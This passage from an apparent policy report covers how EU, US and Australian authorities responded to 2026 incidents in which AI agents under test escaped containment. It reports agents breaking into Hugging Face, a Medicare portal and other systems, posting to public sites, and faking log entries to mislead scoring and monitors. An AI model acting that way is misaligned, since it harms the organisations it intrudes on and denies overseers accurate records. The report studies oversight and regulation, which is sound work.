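But the guidelines do not bind providers. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment. They still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces these rules against model providers and has announced that it will base enforcement on its own interpretation. A company that ignores them risks a fine and years of litigation. Reporting costs much less, so most companies would be wise to follow the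 guidelines even if their lawyers think a court might disagree.

The Commission can therefore obtain many reports without proving that the Act requires them. Its position is weaker when a company refuses to cooperate or when the Commission wants to punish a late report. A judge would start with the words of the Act, and would give the official's remark about models that escape from testing less weight than published guidelines. The Commission's later requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic also did not settle whether the Act required a report, because a request for information is not a finding of a breach.

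Küsters urged the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how developers should report serious incidents that occur during testing before release. He suggested doing this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. Guidance would help companies that want to comply by telling them where to send a report. But it cannot extend the Act to a model that the legislature left out. If the Court of Justice read the testing exclusion broadly, the EU would have to amend the law to make such reports compulsory.

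## The European Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic without first deciding whether the AI Act had required them to report their incidents. Between August and November 2026, it sent each company two formal requests for information. By 4 December, officials had reportedly received the replies and, according to unnamed sources, were planning formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission had not yet announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

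### Private briefings and new powers

According to Reuters, an official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public. OpenAI could have given at most about a day's notice, because its staff connected the Hugging Face attack to the company's agents only a day before the public announcement. Anthropic could have given up to about a week. The official expected more information from both companies and said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

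The Commission could not compel an answer until 2 August, when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. The office also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Such a channel could be valuable, since some OpenAI employees had known about the agents on DseWiki for weeks, and they told a news agency.

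The AI Office had said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss with a provider how it complies with the Act. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, formal powers were for cases where a dialogue did not resolve the office's concerns. But the office used these powers within a month.

### The general requests of August

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. An article on the legal site Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier.

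Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later explained that there were two sets of requests. About ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that other developers received nothing because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence about its safety record.

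The safety requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring models after release. Virkkunen said that evaluating the newest models takes a lot of expertise and enough time, so the Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. A developer whose models had never left a test environment would presumably have faced the same questions.

By 7 September the Commission was also examining OpenAI's incident report on DseWiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take, according to The Next Web. The Commission had published a template for such reports in November 2025. OpenAI's report does not appear to be public, and Regnier did not say whether it met his standard.

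### The scientific panel

On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build more capable ones.

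The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert" to the AI Office about a systemic risk, which can justify an official evaluation of a model. The panel cannot order a company to do anything. No alert about OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known.

Some members already knew the incidents well. Hjalmar Wijk of METR was one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's premises. Maarten Herbosch had co-written the Lawfare article on whether the AI Act required a report. Wijk has read unredacted transcripts that most regulators have probably never seen, but he may not be free to share what OpenAI withheld from the published investigation.

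The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR and other outside specialists to help spot signs of models evading human oversight. But METR also depends on developers' goodwill for access, and it had agreed with Anthropic to investigate that company's incidents. This conflict would be easier to manage if the AI Office used its own legal powers to get access for the experts it relies on.

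### Reports of an investigation in October

Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews reported the same day that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also said the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

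Several outlets then wrote that the Commission was investigating the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, attributed the claim to Euronews and said that The Next Web had not verified it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation in Dublin and that the AI Office had sent the requests on the panel's advice. However, the three topics in her speech match the August requests, which came about six weeks before the panel's special meeting.

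The Commission distinguishes a formal request for information from an investigation. A request comes before a possible investigation and does not imply that the recipient has done anything wrong. On 9 November Virkkunen said that an investigation could still follow, and on 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

Reports also differ on when the Commission first sent formal questions about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's sources said October, which fits the Euronews report. But *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission had sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Her date is more reliable because she runs this area of policy and was speaking on the record three days after the event.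 It also fits a report on the French technology site KultureGeek that counts two requests to each company, the general one in August and this one. The October reports may have described the August requests, or officials may have asked about the incidents informally before sending written questions.

### What the Commission asked

The later questions related much more closely to the incidents. The table combines Virkkunen's descriptions with a spokesperson's list, which Uuk (2026) took from the news site Rapporteur for *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

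| Subject | August, to about ten developers | November, to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | | How many there were, and which models caused them |
| Effects in the EU | | Which incidents happened in Europe or affected organisations there |
| Risk assessment | | How the company has changed it since the incidents |
| Security | How the company protects its models, and whether it runs them in environments they cannot break out of | What the company has changed since the incidents |
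| External evaluation | How the company uses outside experts to test its models | |
| Monitoring | How the company watches a model once it is on the market | Whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor |

The last question concerns future models as well as the events of the summer. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors partly rely on. If new models are harder to monitor, a developer's assurance that it would notice the next containment failure is less reliable.

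The question about Europe is partly about jurisdiction. Hugging Face is based in the United States, and the Commission's case for applying the Act to escaped models depends on an effect on the EU market. A list of affected European organisations would help the Commission argue that case and identify which national authorities to inform about the incidents.

### Why the companies' own accounts fell short

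When journalists asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office, Virkkunen said they had. But she complained, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the reports did not give her officials an overall picture, and that the officials had learned of some cases from the press.

An accurate report on one break-in may not show the AI Office whether there were others, or whether the company's other models behave the same way. To judge a developer's safety practices, officials need totals and comparisons, which are hard to assemble from separate reports whose scope the company chose.

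Virkkunen's other, more troubling explanation was that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The public record supports her. Anthropic's first search missed the intrusion of January 2026, and volunteers exposed the posts on DseWiki. A legal demand can make a company hand over only what it has recorded and found. But it can also give the company a strong reason to search properly, because an incomplete answer to the Commission can lead to a fine.

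The AI Office would still have trouble checking the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### The powers after a request

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing force, backed by fines. The first is the request for information under Article 91. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The information must be relevant to whether the provider complies with the Act, but the AI Office does not need evidence of a breach before it asks. If OpenAI or Anthropic stated how many incidents it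 had found without explaining how it had searched for them, a further request would be the natural response.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly if the information it receives from a request is insufficient, or if the scientific panel issues a qualified alert. The Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its testing and safeguards. For the evaluation, it may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation would make sense if the companies' replies did not show whether models on sale in Europe still take out-of-scope actions, or whether the companies' monitors reliably catch them.

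Testing a model would reveal less about how the summer's containment failures happened. Anthropic's models reached the internet because the company and its testing contractor had misunderstood each other, which an evaluator could fail to discover even after extensive testing of Claude. Mondaq describes separate powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these apply to AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, and Mondaq does not list them among the office's powers over models. A company could also argue that the exclusion for pre-release testing covers agents it runs only in its laboratory.

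Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It must first identify a breach or a serious systemic risk. The public evidence might support an order to isolate test environments better or monitor agents more closely, but it does not come close to justifying a withdrawal. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack never went on sale, so the Commission would have to show a serious risk from another model that Europeans use.

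The Commission could also settle. If a company offers commitments during a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end a case by promising to change their conduct. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government in June, when it wanted Fable 5 back on the market, but neither side published an enforceable agreement. Binding commitments on testing and incident reporting would be enforceable, and the Commission would avoid a long argument about whether the Act covered the incidents.

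Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must establish that the provider breached the Act intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access for an evaluation. Mondaq and The Next Web apply the 3% limit to bad answers too, and Mondaq explains that the 1% figure belongs to a separate rule on AI systems. On that reading, misleading the AI Office about an incident carries the same maximum fine as the safety breach that the incident exposed.

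The Commission had no power to fine model providers when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would have a stronger case over failures after 2 August. OpenAI's containment failure of 20 September is a possible example, especially since the company had tightened its controls the month before. It is not known whether the replies covered it.

None of these powers gives the Commission a routine say before a launch, and the requests do not seem to have delayed any launch. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the Commission confirmed the August requests, and it released GPT-6 Cyber the day before the November questions. It had rated both models Critical for cyber capability. Virkkunen said on 9 October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She is not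 reported to have asked OpenAI to withdraw Astra, which had been on sale for about five weeks by then.

### The proceedings planned for December or January

KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. Ten days later, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Its sources spoke anonymously because the information was confidential. The Commission's spokesperson said officials were still assessing the replies. Both statements can be true, because the Commission can open proceedings without having decided that anyone broke the law.

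Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and KultureGeek notes that this includes risks from developing a model. This duty would be a more promising basis for a case than the reporting duty, because the Commission would not have to prove that the attack caused one of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident. It could instead ask why OpenAI let its evaluations continue after staff had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet.

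The companies would probably rely on the exclusion for testing before release. A Commission official has argued that the Act applies once a model escapes. Even if that is right, it is awkward to claim that an escape retroactively brings a company's earlier research decisions under the Act. The Commission has a better argument for models that were already on the market, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Formal proceedings would probably take a long time. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none led to a fine in the first year. The team working on platforms was also larger than the AI Office's, where 40 of the 140 staff worked on AI safety before August, according to Agence Europe. Those staff must now read replies from about ten developers and handle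 any new case.

It is unclear why the plan covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from Google and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that she knew of incidents at other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published by far the most about their failures, which gives officials more evidence to examine. Google confirmed its three cases only after a newspaper reported them. If the two companies that disclosed most are the only ones to face proceedings, other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. The Commission could weaken that incentive by asking Google and Meta the same questions, and it may have done so without announcing it.

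### Friction with Washington

A case against two American companies would also cause political problems. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September that Washington wanted to cooperate on AI but would not let the EU regulate American companies so heavily that the United States could not beat China, as reported in Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

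The Commission can reply that its rules apply to everyone. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the rules cover advanced models on the European market whether the provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). The August requests support this claim, since they went to companies on three continents. She has also pointed out that several US states are investigating. Those arguments would be weaker if the first formal cases involved only American companies, even though the incidents would explain the choice.

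The US midterm elections in November may have eased the pressure a little. The *Financial Times*, as summarised by Uuk, reported that Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to work with Congress but expected this to take time. The decision on OpenAI and Anthropic would come sooner, with Trump still in office. Bloomberg wrote that the proceedings could raise tensions with the United States, but it did not attribute the possible delay until January to American pressure.

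## State reporting laws and federal inquiries in the United States

California's reporting law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against model providers. It requires frontier developers to tell the state about any "critical safety incident". After the attack on Hugging Face, a state official said that OpenAI had not met the law's threshold. American officials who wanted answers from the company had to use other powers or send it written questions.

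### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

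- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts it at a combined total of fifty deaths and serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage, with amendments that limited some of the categories to events that had caused actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

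The Hugging Face attack falls outside the first three categories. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and Hugging Face's known costs were far below a billion dollars. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers without injuring a patient would probably fall outside them too.

The deception category gives the best argument for a report because it does not depend on injury or damage. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had explored ways to alter or hide the records of what they did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had faked some entries so that they appeared to have run different commands from the ones they ran. The investigators described the faking as small in scale. It seems to have been aimed mainly at the scoring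 system, but a false record can also mislead the staff who monitor the agents.

OpenAI could answer that the deception happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. But the statute excludes only deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its exercise to elicit hacking, not deceit towards OpenAI. The company has a better defence in the requirement that the deception also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some faked log entries might not meet that requirement, although hundreds of agents acting together against another company make the increase in risk harder to dismiss. The case for a report was therefore arguable, and stronger than most public discussion of the law has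 suggested.

California does not seem to have examined it in public. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had said earlier that no company met the law's thresholds when the law passed. After Snow's answer, she listed tests for both company size and harm.

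Snow probably meant the tests for harm, because OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark deals with deception. Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked records, so Cal OES had good reason to reconsider the question.

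### What a report would involve

SB 53, as published on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A company attacked by someone else's model has no duty to report under SB 53, though it may choose to.

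Developers and members of the public file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California's cybersecurity centre, part of Cal OES, runs the portal. Letting the public file reports could help in a case like DseWiki, where volunteers found the evidence before OpenAI said anything.

The public cannot use California's records law to see the reports, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. CalMatters (2025) reported that the governor and legislators would receive them, but that companies could have material removed by calling it a trade secret. Some secrecy is sensible, since a good report might describe a weakness that other models share, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a developer has reported what it should.

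Access to large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use is even more restricted, since only staff with a specific need to know may read them. A developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" instead of submitting them every three months.

The summaries might have given better warning than incident reports, because the trouble at OpenAI began inside the company. A summary covering the spring could have included the unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May. But the duty concerns assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company that saw the behaviour as a nuisance, or as a fault in one test environment, could have left it out.

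A large developer that fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Only the state attorney general can sue, so a victim such as Hugging Face has no claim under the Act. The fine would be negligible for a company the size of OpenAI, but the company might well care about a public lawsuit accusing it of hiding an incident.

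### Whether any developer has filed a report

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, then made his remark about the threshold, but did not answer yes or no. He had said earlier in the hearing that the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures. This suggests that no developer had filed a report on them by then, though one could have reported something else.

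The public also does not know whether anyone filed a report later in the year, mostly because of the confidentiality rules. The state has not yet had to publish anything. Cal OES must send the legislature a report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report may contain very little if no company thinks its incidents meet the definition.

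The state did respond to the disclosures informally. Snow said Cal OES had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 since the incidents and had scheduled more meetings. The office was also writing procedures for handling reports of extreme AI incidents, so that the right agencies would be involved and know their options. These steps are useful, but it is surprising that the office was still working out what to do with a serious report seven months after the law took effect.

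Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. That may be true of the facts the companies chose to publish. But Mission Local reports that the outside investigators at OpenAI had agreed, at the company's request, not to examine how well it had investigated or fixed the problem. Cal OES could usefully have asked about both, if it had the authority and the staff.

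### Proposals to widen the California law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. Audits might have found the weak monitoring at OpenAI, or they might have missed it as OpenAI's own security staff did.

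OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This would be an improvement, because it covers the period when most of the 2026 incidents happened and does not require an injury. It would apply to the Hugging Face attack and to the Claude model that got into a live database. It would probably not apply to DseWiki, where agents posted on a public site and took nothing confidential. The passage Engadget quotes also proposes a duty to monitor, but unless the state added a duty to report the results, Cal OES could still learn about incidents from the news.

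A smaller gap is that SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. She suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the amount of training computation at which the law applies. The current limit made sense when only the largest models could do much damage, but a smaller model can now break into a poorly defended company.

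*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Under this approach, the state trusts developers to manage risks and explain their methods, and public bodies check their claims. So far, California has relied on developers' claims much more than it has checked them. The report acknowledges that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

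On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and state powers to respond to emergencies, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). None of these measures would bind developers unless the legislature passed them.

### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

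New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report, a shorter deadline than California's. Fischer and Presta found that the two laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Developers may therefore not have to report similar breakouts under the new laws either.

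In September OpenAI announced that it would voluntarily aim to disclose incidents within six business days, or 12 for minor investigations. The table applies each deadline to the Hugging Face attack, as if they all ran from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to the company's agents.

| Source of the deadline | Time allowed | Hypothetical due date |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | 72 hours | 23 July |
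| OpenAI's main target | 6 business days | 28 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |
| OpenAI's target for minor investigations | 12 business days | 5 August |

The EU's Code of Practice would have required a first report by 25 July. On 21 July, before any of these dates, OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so a deadline would have made little difference. A deadline would matter more when the public has not heard about an incident, as with the GitHub posting that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose.

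OpenAI's targets have one advantage over the state laws: the company can apply them to incidents that no statute covers. However, OpenAI decides which investigations are minor, nobody can fine it for being late, and it can drop the targets at any time. A limit of 12 business days is also at least 16 calendar days, slightly longer than California allows for an incident serious enough to meet its definition.

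### State attorneys general

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, attorneys general from several states wrote to the company about the attack without waiting for new reporting laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their letter relies on press reports from Reuters and Tom's Hardware for basic facts about the escape and the intrusion that followed.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further on 24 August, announcing a subpoena that requires OpenAI to respond to an investigation into its oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Unlike a letter, a subpoena is a legal order that OpenAI could not ignore. Alabama did this without a frontier AI law of its own.

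California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. He also enforces SB 53, so he is well placed to decide whether the faked records should have led to a report. Mission Local does not report which law he is relying on, and he may prefer a simpler claim under another statute.

### Senator Hawley's questions to OpenAI

In Congress, the most detailed demand came from Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent Sam Altman a six-page letter on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that the letter asked 16 questions and demanded records on OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity. Hawley set a deadline of 1 October.

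Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the agents' behaviour. He cited the limits of the outside investigation as a reason for his own inquiry. The investigators had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the problem, and he complained particularly about their lack of access to the main model and about OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI's own account says its staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June, which supports part of his charge. Whether that was reckless depends on what those employees understood at the time, which internal records could show.

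A senator's letter has much less legal force than a request for information from the AI Office. Senate rules let committees and subcommittees subpoena documents and testimony, but press accounts of Hawley's inquiry describe only a letter. OpenAI would face no automatic penalty for declining to answer it, although knowingly giving false information to a congressional investigation can be a crime.

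In OpenAI's first response, spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI does not appear to have published answers to the 16 questions since. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from the company "to little avail".

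Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess the safety of OpenAI's models. This request may have been more practical than Hawley's, because specialists at those agencies would make better use of technical records than a subcommittee on disasters could. Like Hawley's, however, it relied on OpenAI's cooperation.

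Democrats won the Senate in November, so a Democrat should take over Hawley's subcommittee in January. The new chair could continue his inquiry and seek a subpoena, or let the inquiry lapse.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has stronger powers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

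In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this. The details come from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and material on privacy policies. It also planned to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other companies later.

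Federal law lets the FTC use such a demand to obtain documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC does not first have to show that the company broke the law or that an incident met a statutory definition. OpenAI could therefore have to give a consumer protection agency records about the Hugging Face attack, even though it had no clear duty to report the attack to any federal body.

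The FTC's legal theory is less certain. The agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It may have requested marketing materials to compare the companies' safety promises with what their models did. A deception claim would be strongest against a company that had promised specific controls it did not have. But this approach is hardest on companies that describe their safeguards in detail, because they make more promises they could break than developers that say little publicly.

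An unfairness claim would require a practice that causes substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, whether or not the company made a promise. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack that began inside another company's test, but the FTC would still need to show an injury to consumers, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The investigation could lead to civil penalties, but the more usual result for a first unfair or deceptive act is an order governing the company's future conduct, with penalties if the company later breaks it.

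The October demands appear to be the latest step the FTC has confirmed. An investigation of this kind can easily take more than a year, and the agency usually keeps the documents confidential while it continues. Awkwardly, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which seems aimed more at keeping American companies ahead than at regulating them, Engadget notes.

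In the same week as the FTC's demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws.

### Moves towards a federal duty to report

The White House began asking for reports in October, after another set of incidents. Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. None of the applications was processed, and the department's systems were not compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

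The Super Intelligence Force said in a statement that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News, which relays Axios' report through the Anadolu Agency, adds that the report does not describe how the government would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. No federal statute clearly supports the statement, so it is best read as a strong request, though developers will remember what happened to Fable 5 in June.

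Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, was more careful, saying on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting and wanted a process for companies and federal agencies to identify harms and coordinate their responses. He also said that a developer is still responsible when its model acts alone: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

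Some members of Congress want to go much further than reporting requirements. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Representative Greg Casar was to sponsor the House version. The new regulator could presumably require incident reports, but the Associated Press account carried by Boston 25 News does not describe a reporting duty. The bill would have to overcome opposition from a president who has vowed never to stifle AI.

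A narrower bill could do more about the problems of 2026. It would need to cover models in training and testing, and require a report when a model enters another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt. It should also name one agency to receive the reports and give it the power to ask further questions. The administration ought to find such a bill easier to accept because it would not require the government to license models or delay a release.

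California's SB 53 lets Cal OES recognise equivalent federal reporting requirements, so a developer could satisfy the state by following the federal rules. Clayton's task force has 120 days from 4 October to send its recommendations to the president. That deadline falls at the beginning of February 2027, a month after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

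## Australia and the breach of its Medicare portal

Australia had no law on AI incident reporting in 2026 either, and its government was itself a victim of the breach. On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

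### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States).

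In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the agent viewed aggregate statistics that were not public, and that the portal does not contain individuals' private or financial data. The absence of such data is more reassuring than OpenAI's review, because the agent could not have seen it there even if the review had missed something.

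One Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, contradicts OpenAI's statement by listing login information among the material the agent retrieved. Its source is a consumer technology site, so it is weak evidence against that statement. The discrepancy still matters because stolen credentials could have allowed a second intrusion.

The portal was one of several sites involved. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names the health institute, a crime statistics office in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria as possibly affected. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

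### How the message reached the prime minister

Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents. TechRadar is the source for the date Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national agency for cyber security and signals intelligence.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
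| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the public inbox |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily sweep |
| 14 September | The team starts checking the flaw, and its head, Garrett McDonald, alerts other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells ASD |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
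| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has made the breach public |

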